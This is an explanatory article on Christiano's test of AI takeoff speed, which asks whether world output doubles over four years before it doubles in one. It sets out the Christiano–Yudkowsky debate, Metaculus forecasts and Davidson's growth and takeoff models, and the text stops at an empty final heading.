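# Christiano's GDP-doubling test of AI takeoff speed in forecasts and growth models

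## The doubling criterion and what it requires of world output

The doubling criterion uses a single figure, world output, to test how abruptly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) transforms the world. "Takeoff" is the field's word for AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and as fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the test in February 2018. Forecasters have since written questions that resolve on it, and growth modelers have restated it in their own terms.

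In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, noted that people who discuss takeoff speed rarely specify what would show that a takeoff had occurred at all. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a measurable test. He predicted that "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" would come "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would precede a two-year doubling, and meant the pattern to continue at the same four-to-one ratio.

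World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the value of all the goods and services that the world produces in a year, after correction for inflation. The criterion concerns this measured quantity. The abilities of AI systems enter only through their effect on it. A doubling time of T years corresponds to a steady annual growth rate of 2^(1/T) − 1, which gives these values:

| Doubling time | Annual growth |
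|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about the 2018 post, Christiano put world output growth at 3 to 4% a year. The highest recent figure he found was 5.5%, in 2006–07. Four years of 3% growth raise output by less than 13%. Even a slow takeoff requires a 100% increase in the same time, which no living person has seen. Growth need not be steady over the four years. Successive rates of 5, 12, 22 and 40% also double output, though no single year comes close to doubling it. If output never doubles within four years, neither "slow" nor "fast" applies.

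### Why Christiano expected the four-year doubling first

Christiano's argument begins with AI powerful enough to make world output grow far faster than it does today. He treated growth as a good indicator of the AI's other consequences, including large military advantages. He argued that less powerful but still very powerful AI would come first, and that it might bring growth of 50% a year but not 100%. He thought the gap between the two would likely be years rather than months or decades.

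The last step depends on the length of the gap between weaker and stronger AI. If output grows 50% a year, it doubles in about 1.7 years, so a two-year gap would easily satisfy the criterion. A six-month gap would add only about 22% to output, and whether output doubled within four years would then depend on how much growth had already picked up. Someone could therefore accept that weaker AI comes first and greatly raises growth, and still expect a fast takeoff because the gap is short.

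For the middle step, Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone generally builds it earlier. He added that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have nearly as large an effect. The same reasoning applies to funding. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody would have found it worthwhile to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect the profits in the meantime. Christiano thought the historical record supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

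The counterexample Christiano took most seriously was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, yet only humans build nuclear plants. If the last precursor of advanced AI resembles a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and AI will have little effect on the economy until advanced AI arrives. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness. Progress on a quantity people deliberately improve tends to be smoother than progress on a side effect.

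Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will arrive abruptly, went through the post line by line in 2021. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes their dispute as a continuation of Yudkowsky's older one with the economist Robin Hanson, with Christiano taking over Hanson's gradualist side. Yudkowsky agreed that precursors would exist but denied that their effects would be proportional to how close they were to the final system. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not simply versions of the Flyer that flew 80% slower. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, with little visible effect just below it and runaway growth just above.

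Yudkowsky's second objection was about institutions. He said developers can already design a vaccine in a day and regulators take up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to output. Similarly, AI can't add to housing output if nobody has permission to build the houses. In the debate, he therefore expected world GDP to stay on trend until the world ended suddenly.

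Christiano replied that a system from years earlier could have done in a month whatever the final system could do in a day, and that the earlier system would have set off the change. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by then, which leaves less room for a lone prototype to leap ahead. This is a reasonable answer to the first objection but a weaker one to the second, which requires no jump in capabilities. AI could improve steadily for a decade while law and habit kept it out of most of the economy, and the growth that followed would still count as fast under the criterion.

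"Slow" here means gradual, not necessarily late. Christiano stressed that in his view AI has a larger impact on the world, and has it sooner. In his fast scenario, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3000% without a period at 30%. In his slow one, the world is already changing wildly when the most powerful systems appear. Yudkowsky called the word "sooner" disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect big effects to be further from the present. Christiano's claim holds if the arrival date of superintelligence is fixed, since a gradual takeoff then brings the upheaval earlier. But that date is disputed, and the doubling criterion doesn't settle it. Christiano also expected his slow takeoff to take only a few years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale.

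### Two readings of "before"

The criterion requires the four-year doubling to come before the one-year doubling, but it does not specify whether to compare the beginnings or the ends of the two intervals.

Suppose first that the four-year interval need only end before the one-year interval ends. Take an economy with an output of 100 that grows at 3% a year for three years, to about 109, and then doubles in the fourth year, to about 219. This takeoff is abrupt, but output more than doubles over the whole four years. A four-year window shifted a few days earlier still contains a doubling and ends before the one-year doubling does, so the takeoff counts as slow. On this reading the criterion is close to a tautology, because nearly every economy that doubles in one year also doubles over a four-year window around that year. The only exceptions are economies that shrank badly just beforehand.

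The criterion becomes informative if the four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling starts. The same economy then fails the test, because its output grew by only 9% in the three years before its sudden doubling, or about 13% over four years at the same rate. AI Impacts, with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as corresponding author, adopted this strict version. It checked, for every case in which the economy doubled in n years, whether the economy had finished a doubling in 4n years or less before the n-year doubling began.

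The word "complete" in Christiano's sentence suggests the strict reading but doesn't settle it, and a later calculation is better evidence. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objected that AI might advance gradually and still be too small a part of the economy to affect GDP until just before it became transformative. An unsigned reply, evidently Christiano's because its writer treats the criterion as his own, worked through a simple model. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output also reaches 1, and total output grows from 2 to 4 over the next year. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output was 1/81 and total output was about 1.01, so the total grew 1.98-fold in those four years. Ordinary growth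 in human output would raise that factor above 2, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

The reply uses the strict reading in use, which counts only the four years before the one-year doubling starts. In the model, if AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is half of human output. Total output has then risen by about 50% over the previous four years. Because it has not doubled in that time, this is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew smoothly and exponentially throughout.

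Christiano believed that the economic output of AI was at that time growing by more than a factor of three a year. On its own, his model therefore pointed to a fast takeoff, but he expected several factors to slow it. Humans and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each produces apart, which makes AI valuable earlier. AI research also needs computers and large training runs, which grow more slowly than AI labor. Investment cannot keep rising at its recent pace. But developers might also speed up progress by putting much of their AI labor back into AI research while that labor was still equivalent to only millions of people. A commenter in the same exchange thought the first factor was small enough to ignore, and said they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about it. A good part of the disagreement about the criterion is therefore about how well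 people and machines complement each other at work.

AI Impacts applied the strict test to estimates of world output reaching back to prehistory and found two apparent failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled within any 4,000-year period. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, with no sign of an earlier doubling within any 24,000-year period. No doubling since 3000 BC fails the test, though the one in the three centuries after 1300 comes close, passing only because output had already doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period. The evidence for the two failures is thin. Most of the series comes from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, who derived early output largely from population estimates, and AI Impacts had to extrapolate from a handful of points for the oldest period. Christiano nevertheless conceded that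 he had been wrong to think, when he chose his threshold, that a fast takeoff would have no plausible precedent, though he suspected that better data would make the early accelerations less abrupt.

Even the strict reading of the criterion has odd cases. When Yudkowsky discussed a possible bet on 10% growth in one year, he wanted to exclude growth on paper that merely recovered what a pandemic had taken away. Similarly, an economy that lost half its output in a catastrophe and regained it within four years would meet the doubling criterion. Yudkowsky's own scenario raises another problem, because nobody would be alive to compile the statistics. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling.

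### What a basket of goods can hide

Correcting for inflation is a more practical difficulty. Statisticians cannot add up haircuts and computers directly, so they compare what people spend with the price of a basket of goods. The result depends on which goods are in the basket.

Suppose a basket of goods costs 100, with 50 spent on each half. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper and leaves the second half alone, the basket costs 55 and the same money buys 1.82 baskets, so measured output rises by 82%. If AI instead makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs 50.005 and the same money buys just under two baskets. Measured output never quite doubles, however cheap the first half becomes, because the second half still costs 50. But once the second half makes up almost the whole price, cutting its price by a few percent would more than double output from its original level.

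The example assumes that people keep buying the two halves in fixed proportions, which is the worst case for GDP as an indicator. Suppose instead that people buy so much more of the cheap goods that these keep half of all spending, and that statisticians update the basket continuously. Measured output then rises about 3.2-fold for the tenfold price cut and 100-fold for the larger one, and the problem disappears. The realistic outcome depends on how much more of the cheap goods people want. Demand for software and written advice may level off fairly soon. If it does, output is a poor indicator of whether the world is already in upheaval when the most powerful AI arrives, which is what Christiano wanted it to show. This is one of several reasons critics later doubted that GDP is the right measure.

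Christiano came to accept a version of the point. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some plausible measures of output and slow on others, depending mostly on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. One could count human mental work as equally valuable in every field, or value everything by its expected future returns. On the second definition, he thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely. National accounts use neither method. They record a company's in-house research at roughly what it cost, so a discovery that transforms the following decade is counted, in the year it is made, as the salaries and computing bills behind it.

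## Metaculus questions and personal forecasts on the criterion

Christiano's sentence became a forecasting question within five weeks on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and submit probabilities for future events. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) opened on 29 March and keeps his wording. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the pooled forecast is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

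Two later questions are closely related. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050* (Kiely, 2020) omits the comparison with a one-year doubling. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (Metaculus, 2022) covers Christiano's companion prediction. All three questions concern measured output, and none of their titles mentions AI.

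| Question | Opened | Forecasters | Forecast, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion question (no. 736): four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | March 2018 | 222 | 57% |
| Eight-year question (no. 10574): eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | April 2022 | 45 | 61% |
| 2050 question (no. 5406): any four-year doubling before 2050 | October 2020 | 92 | 43% |

The Metaculus forecast on the criterion question has barely moved. It was also 57% in the winter of 2024–25, when the middle half of individual forecasts ranged from 43% to 67%. None of these figures reflects AI developments in 2026.

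Metaculus will stop taking forecasts on all three questions around the start of 2030 and lists resolution dates around the start of 2050. Forecasting will almost certainly end before the answer is known, because if world output grows 3% in 2026, it would have to grow about 25% in each of the next three years to complete a four-year doubling by the start of 2030.

### Do the forecasts cohere?

If the criterion question resolves "no" when nothing has doubled by 2050, every "yes" requires a four-year doubling before 2050. The 2050 question requires only that doubling, so the criterion question cannot be more probable. Yet the criterion question is at 57% and the 2050 question at 43%. The gap was wider in December 2024, when the 2050 question was at 34% on Metaculus.

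The figures are consistent if 57% is the probability that takeoff is slow, given that one happens. The 2050 question resolves "yes" in a slow takeoff and in nearly every fast one, because a one-year doubling almost always means there is a four-year doubling too. So 43% is roughly the chance of any takeoff before 2050, made up of about 25% for a slow takeoff (0.57 × 43%) and 18% for a fast one. The remaining 57% is the chance of no takeoff by then, and it matches the first 57% only by coincidence.

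The figures are also consistent if the criterion question has no deadline. The 57% is then the chance that a slow takeoff ever happens. At most 43 percentage points of that can come from a slow takeoff before 2050, so at least 14 must come from a later one.

The wording favors the version without a deadline. The title of the criterion question names no year, whereas Kiely put "before 2050" in his. Metaculus tells question writers to state in the text any period a question covers, and says its listed resolution dates are often only approximate. A title is weak evidence, though, because the written resolution criteria determine the outcome. The two coherent versions are close in practice, because without a deadline the question stays open forever if output never doubles quickly, and forecasts are scored only if a takeoff happens.

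Forecasters' behavior is also weak evidence that they did not have a 2050 deadline in mind for both questions. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the forecast on the 2050 question rose nine points, while the forecast on the criterion question did not change. People who had that deadline in mind for both should have raised both. But each question gained only one forecaster in that time, so many of the forecasts may be old. The two groups also differ in size and membership, so their medians can conflict even if every member is consistent.

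The ambiguity in "before" also affects the criterion question. On any reading except the strict one, nearly every takeoff counts as slow, so a forecast conditional on takeoff should be close to 100%. A figure of 57% suggests that most forecasters have the strict reading in mind.

The forecasts for the eight-year question and the criterion question are close, at 61% and 57%, but an economy could pass either test and fail the other, so the eight-year question is not just an easier version. An economy that grew 9% a year for eight years and then doubled in one would pass the eight-year test but fail the four-year test, since four years at 9% add only 41%. If annual growth instead jumped from 3% to 41%, stayed there for two years and only later reached 100%, the economy would fail the eight-year test but pass the four-year test.

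### Questions about the size and date of the growth

Other Metaculus questions concern the speed and timing of output growth, not the order of the doublings. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed* (January 2020), Matthew Barnett asked whether world output would then grow by at least 30% in any of the following 15 years. Tom Davidson later used the same growth rate as his threshold for explosive growth. The Metaculus forecast for Barnett's question was 58% in October 2025, from 174 forecasters. A "yes" would be weak evidence about the doubling criterion, because growth passes through 30% in a slow takeoff and can jump past it in a fast one. One year of 30% growth followed by three of 3% would not double output.

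A related question is when output will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recovery from a catastrophe, which the doubling criterion would count. In October 2025 the median answer from 114 forecasters was January 2055, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from December 2035 to 2123. This implies slightly less than even odds of such a year before 2050, roughly matching the 43% on the 2050 question.

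It agrees less well with Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*. Caplan, an economist, bet that output would not exceed 130% of its earlier peak in any year before 2043. In December 2024, 37 forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning, implying a 15% chance of growth that fast. Yet forecasters on the date question gave a 25% chance of such growth by the end of 2035. A general shift in opinion between the two forecasts does not explain the gap well, since the median date had moved later, from 2051 to 2055. Gaps of about ten points between these small groups probably mean little, and the same caution applies to the 14-point gap between the criterion question and the 2050 question.

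Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) had a median of $348 trillion in 2020 dollars in January 2025, with a quarter of the probability above $1,115 trillion. World output in 2020 was about $85 trillion at market exchange rates, so reaching $1,115 trillion would be a thirteenfold increase. If growth stays at 3% until 2035, output would then have to grow 19% a year to reach that level by 2047, which would double it every four years. A quarter of the probability is therefore on paths that very likely include a four-year doubling, which is consistent with the 34% on the 2050 question at about the same time.

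Two more questions measure growth from the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive work as well as a human professional, though a question may define it differently. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) concerns the first year in which output is 25% above every earlier year. In October 2025, the median forecast among 65 forecasters was 3.4 years after AGI. The forecasts gave a 25% probability that this growth would come at least 1.6 years before AGI, which is the order Christiano's argument suggests.

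Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth* (2024) had a median of 9.45% from 32 forecasters in June 2025. Growth at that rate doubles output in just under eight years, so it falls well short of a slow takeoff. The median is roughly compatible with a 25% year only 3.4 years after AGI if the average covers the whole five years. For example, successive rates of 3, 4, 6, 11 and 25% compound to an average of 9.5%.

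### The forecasts of 2021

Several people gave their own probabilities in the discussion after Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate was published. Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff under the criterion, the same figure he had given in 2018. He put 10 to 20% on the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines.

One commenter inferred a 70% chance of a slow takeoff from Christiano's 30% chance of a fast one. This does not follow, because Christiano also gave probabilities of 10 to 20% to other strange futures that are neither slow nor fast takeoffs. These include runaway growth never happening, and a single dominant power halting growth before output can double in four years. If these two together have a probability of 10 to 20%, the chance of a slow takeoff is 50 to 60%, close to the Metaculus forecast.

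Kokotajlo put about 70% on a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense and about 85% under the output definition. The additional 15 points presumably cover worlds in which AI's abilities rise gradually but output does not double in time. Yudkowsky gave no number but called the absence of an earlier four-year doubling "a massively overdetermined point". Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would put 5% on a slow takeoff, 80% on a fast one and 15% on something else.

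Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explained that someone with Yudkowsky's views would put slow takeoff far below 30% because it requires many conditions to hold together. Output must at some point double in one year, after an earlier doubling in four years. AI capable of driving the earlier doubling must be possible to build before the world ends. Neither that AI nor any other route may lead to superintelligence within four years. People must choose to develop this weaker AI and use it across a wide range of industries, and regulators must let them. A one-word reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, affirmed this account.

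The length of such a list does little by itself to show that the outcome is unlikely. Six independent conditions that are each 90% likely have a 53% chance of all being met, and each would have to be only about 60% likely for that chance to fall to 5%. These conditions are also far from independent. If weaker AI is very profitable, companies have reason to build it, use it widely and press governments for permission. The list also need not include a later one-year doubling, because once output has doubled in four years without one, the four-year doubling has already come first.

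Christiano had answered parts of the argument in the debate. He replied to Yudkowsky's objection about regulation by listing things that AI could still improve: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might forbid building these things, but he thought it improbable that all would. He also denied that AI had to spread to every workplace. Google was then about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20%. He conceded that a fast takeoff was very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

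Christiano conceded more on the condition about time, which is harder to answer. Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff hardly fits with world-ending AI arriving in less than ten years, because the industry would have no time to mature and output would have no time to double. Christiano agreed that such an early arrival would leave no time for broad economic effects, and in that case his median takeoff length was more like a year. But he did not think the arguments for such an early arrival justified giving it a probability of 20% or more.

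Suppose Christiano gave a 15% chance to arrival within ten years and thought takeoff would be fast in 90% of those cases. Early arrival would then account for 13.5 percentage points of his 30% probability of a fast takeoff, and his probability of a fast takeoff given a later arrival would be about 19%. If the chance of early arrival were 50% and both conditional probabilities stayed the same, the total would rise from 30% to 55%. Much of the apparent disagreement about the shape of takeoff could therefore come from disagreement about when it will happen.

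### Forecasts that a catastrophe would leave unscored

If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to resolve the criterion question against Christiano, which affects what a rational forecaster should enter. Take the guess at Yudkowsky's view, 5% slow, 80% fast and 15% something else, and suppose that nobody survives a fast takeoff. A forecaster who holds this view and reports it honestly enters 5%. One who cares only about the score ignores the 80%, because those outcomes will never be scored. If the remaining 15% resolves "no", the best entry is 5/(5 + 15), or 25%. If Metaculus instead annuls the question in that 15%, only slow takeoffs produce a score, and the best entry is close to 100%.

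Metaculus warns question writers about this kind of imbalance, in which the only realistic outcomes are "yes" and annulment. The criterion question has this problem only for people who expect a fast takeoff to be fatal. It is hard to know how much this distorts the 57%. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists leaderboards, prizes and the wish to be right among forecasters' motives, and a score due in 2050 is a weak incentive to misreport a belief. The same article reports that events the pooled forecast puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. That record includes only questions that someone was alive to resolve, so it does little to show whether the 57% is distorted.

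Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when they tried to arrange a bet. Christiano proposed one on world output growing 10% in a year "before doom", then noticed that Yudkowsky could not win it until doom came. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth plainly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. He then asked what they could observe before the world ended that would look to Christiano like the beginning of his own scenario. Christiano suggested a sudden jump in some field where people already cared about the results, but they ended the conversation without settling on a test. The test would have to measure what AI systems can do, since Yudkowsky expects output to look ordinary until doom.

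## Davidson's 2021 growth report and 2023 takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to explain what would make output double so fast, which Metaculus forecasters don't have to do when they enter a probability. In his 2021 *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he asked whether AI could raise the growth of world output to 30% a year, ten times its recent rate. In 2023 he modeled how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it.

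### How AI could raise growth to 30%

According to one family of growth theories, for most of history a useful idea such as a better farming technique let the land feed more people, and more people had more ideas. In Davidson's example, every 100 ideas allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to find the first 100, a larger one 1,000 years to find the next 100, and a still larger one only 300, so growth speeds up. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in the leading economies leveled off. AI that could replace human workers, including researchers, would restore this feedback loop, because better chips, better algorithms and more wealth would all allow more AI systems to run, and these would produce more ideas.

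Davidson gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%. He put more than 30% on human-level AI arriving early enough for this, and more than a third on explosive growth following if it did. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were more confident, giving even odds of a roughly tenfold acceleration by 2100 in a 2023 analysis that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes.

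Like the Metaculus questions about 30% growth, Davidson's threshold depends on the peak growth rate of measured output, not the order of the doublings. Four years of 19% growth satisfy Christiano's test, although growth never becomes explosive. A single year at 30% counts as explosive but doesn't complete a four-year doubling. The two criteria overlap when fast growth lasts, since three years at 30% multiply output by 2.2. Davidson's 10% probability therefore covers both slow and fast takeoffs, with no way to divide it between them.

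In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones thought 30% growth very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks. When people become extremely good at producing something, its price falls and it shrinks as a share of the economy. A single farmer with a combine harvester can harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours, yet agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Growth then depends on things that remain expensive, such as mending a window or crossing town. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that, with a standard value for how well tasks substitute for one another, output would rise fourfold, and that growth could be fast during that rise.

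That value is the elasticity of substitution, which Davidson set at two-thirds. In the same formula, Jones's 50% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. If workers stay in their present tasks, output doubles once AI is infinitely productive at 29% of tasks under Davidson's value, or 69% under the lower value. With strong bottlenecks, AI could therefore take over most of the economy's tasks before output doubled. If the remaining tasks followed quickly, there would be little time for a four-year doubling to come first.

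### From one threshold to a series of ratios

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarizes the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, in which Davidson quotes Christiano's criterion and restates it as the ratio between successive doubling times of output. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls takeoff fast if the ratio is 4 or more, slow if it is 2 or less, and medium if it is in between. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2.

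Davidson's restatement doesn't always agree with Christiano's headline test, which depends only on what happens before the first one-year doubling. Davidson instead judges a takeoff by its largest ratio. His own example contains a ratio of 4, which makes it fast on his scale, but it is slow by Christiano's test because output doubles in two years before it doubles in one.

Davidson calculated past ratios from a dataset by his colleague David Roodman. The more recent ones are as follows:

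| Period ending | Ratio to the previous period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 2.0 | 539 |
| 1820 | 2.4 | 223 |
| 1870 | 2.7 | 83 |
| 1913 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 1940 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 1962 | 1.2 | 26 |
| 1977 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 2000 | 0.7 | 23 |
| 2019 | 1.2 | 19 |

The full series begins in 5000 BC, and none of its ratios exceeds 2.7. If every doubling from now on were 2.7 times as fast as the one before, doubling times would fall from 19 years to 7, then 2.6, then just under 1. That would be a slow takeoff lasting about a decade.

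The doubling around the start of agriculture, which AI Impacts found to fail the strict test, is a possible precedent for a ratio above 4. It falls just where Davidson's series begins. At its earlier pace, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, but it doubled in 6,000. That gives a ratio of 7.5, though the 45,000 years are extrapolated from a 15,000-year period in which output grew by only a third of the amount needed to double. Jones had already objected to arguments from ratios on similar grounds, since modern growth is ten times ancient growth if the ancient rate was 0.3% a year, and a hundred times if it was 0.03%. The ratios since 1820 are much less sensitive to such errors.

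Davidson's best guess for the transition to advanced AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. This guess is close to Christiano's boundary. Davidson put the probability of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%, but he also thought it plausible that every ratio would stay below 2.

### Why Davidson measured tasks instead of output

Davidson's main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The measure tracks capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities rise, while ratios of output doubling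 times track impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on the world rise.

He thought impact was probably the more important of the two, but harder to forecast. Forecasting output requires forecasting abilities and also making assumptions about regulation, equipment and the labor of fitting AI into companies. Output can also stall while abilities improve, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might therefore raise output by much less than a factor of two. Economic signs may also appear long after AI has become dangerous, a criticism of GDP that Davidson credits to Kokotajlo as well.

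The drawback is that nobody can yet measure what share of tasks AI could automate, whereas statisticians publish output figures every year. Davidson acknowledged that such quantities may be artifacts of a growth model. He also called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to output, a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labor.

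### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The Full Takeoff Model ties AI's abilities to the effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of the money spent on computing, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AGI would take 10^36 operations and training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32. That gap is four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

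The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2. After using both language models, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude of computation. The relation between brain size and intelligence in humans suggests only one or two, but AI may be far better at some tasks than at others, which would widen the gap.

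If AI did none of the work itself, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years. A more careful version of this calculation gives 12. Automation shortens the crossing through a loop that the model repeats at every time step:

1. The size of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do.
2. AI takes over that share of the work in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, as far as there is computing power to run it.
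3. Research then yields better algorithms and chips, and higher output pays for more chips.
4. The next training run is therefore larger, and AI can do more tasks.

The model assumes that once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending on research and chips accelerates. Each doubling of the total software research done so far yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Any figure above 1 means that if AI did all the software research, progress could keep accelerating without additional chips. With Davidson's best guess for every input, the crossing takes about five years.

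The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates the effect on output with a simplified equation:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

Here Y is world output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is human labor, C is the effective compute used in production, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. Compute drops out of the equation at f = 0, and human labor drops out at f = 1. If effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year (a continuous rate of 100%) and f stays constant, AI adds 50 × f percentage points to the continuous growth rate of output, or 5 points at f = 0.1, 30 at 0.6 and 40 at 0.8.

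If f rises quickly from below 0.1 to above 0.8, output can go from doubling every 20 years to doubling every two, which is a fast takeoff by Davidson's ratio. This can happen without a jump in abilities at any point. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

The full model has tighter bottlenecks than this equation. Leaving capital aside, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, because workers move to the other half. It raises output at most eightfold, however many AI systems run. The eightfold limit is the fourfold gain from Davidson's reply to Jones multiplied by the twofold gain from moving workers.

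### What the simulations found

*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the research group Epoch AI programmed the model and ran it with 10,000 sets of inputs. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is 3.6 years. Davidson's personal median was 3 years. His range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he allowed for sudden jumps in ability and for delays that the model leaves out.

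The result depends heavily on how hard AGI is to build. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. If AGI is easier to build, the gap is smaller, and developers can cross much of it by devoting a larger share of the world's existing chips to one training run. This supports Kokotajlo's argument to Christiano that if AGI arrives early, there is little time for a slow takeoff.

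The model also helps clarify the dispute over whether a slow takeoff brings AI's effects sooner. If the training requirement for AGI is fixed, a wider gap means that useful AI appears earlier and speeds up the remaining research, so AGI arrives earlier even though takeoff lasts longer, as Christiano's claim suggests. But nobody knows the requirement, and a low one brings both early AGI and a fast takeoff. This second pattern fits Yudkowsky's observation that people who expect slow takeoffs usually expect big effects later.

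### Does output pass Christiano's test in the model?

Davidson published the median doubling time of world output at several points before AI could automate all cognitive tasks:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time (years) | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% |

Davidson did not apply Christiano's test to these medians, so the following calculation is not his. If the continuous growth rate rises exponentially between the points and keeps rising at the same pace after the last one, the first one-year doubling starts about 1.8 years before full automation.

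The strict reading uses the four years before the one-year doubling starts. Output grows by about 7% until the five-year mark, by 64% over the next three years, and by 5% in the final two months. The total rise is 1.8-fold, just short of doubling, so the takeoff is fast. It is also fast by Davidson's ratio, because the doubling that ends when the one-year doubling starts takes about 5.3 years. Drawing straight lines between the growth rates gives a four-year rise of 1.9-fold, and drawing them between the doubling times gives 1.7-fold.

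This is weak evidence about what the model predicts, because Davidson took the median of each quantity separately. The run with the median growth rate five years before full automation may not be the run with the median rate one year before, so many individual runs could pass the test even though the path through the medians fails it.

Davidson also warned that these growth rates are too high, since the model ignores delays in putting AI to use. How such delays affect the test depends on their pattern. If every use of AI came two years late, the same doublings would happen in the same order, two years later. If delays were longer for weaker AI than for stronger AI, as Davidson thought likely, there would be less early growth and the later growth would happen over a shorter period, making a fast takeoff more likely. If industries adopted advanced AI one after another over many years, growth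 could spread out enough to make the takeoff slow.

The model probably also understates growth because it leaves out AI's effect on research in fields other than chips and algorithms, such as medicine and energy. Davidson expected this effect to matter less at first than AI's direct work in producing goods and services, because additional production raises output immediately, while additional research takes years to do so.

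### Later models

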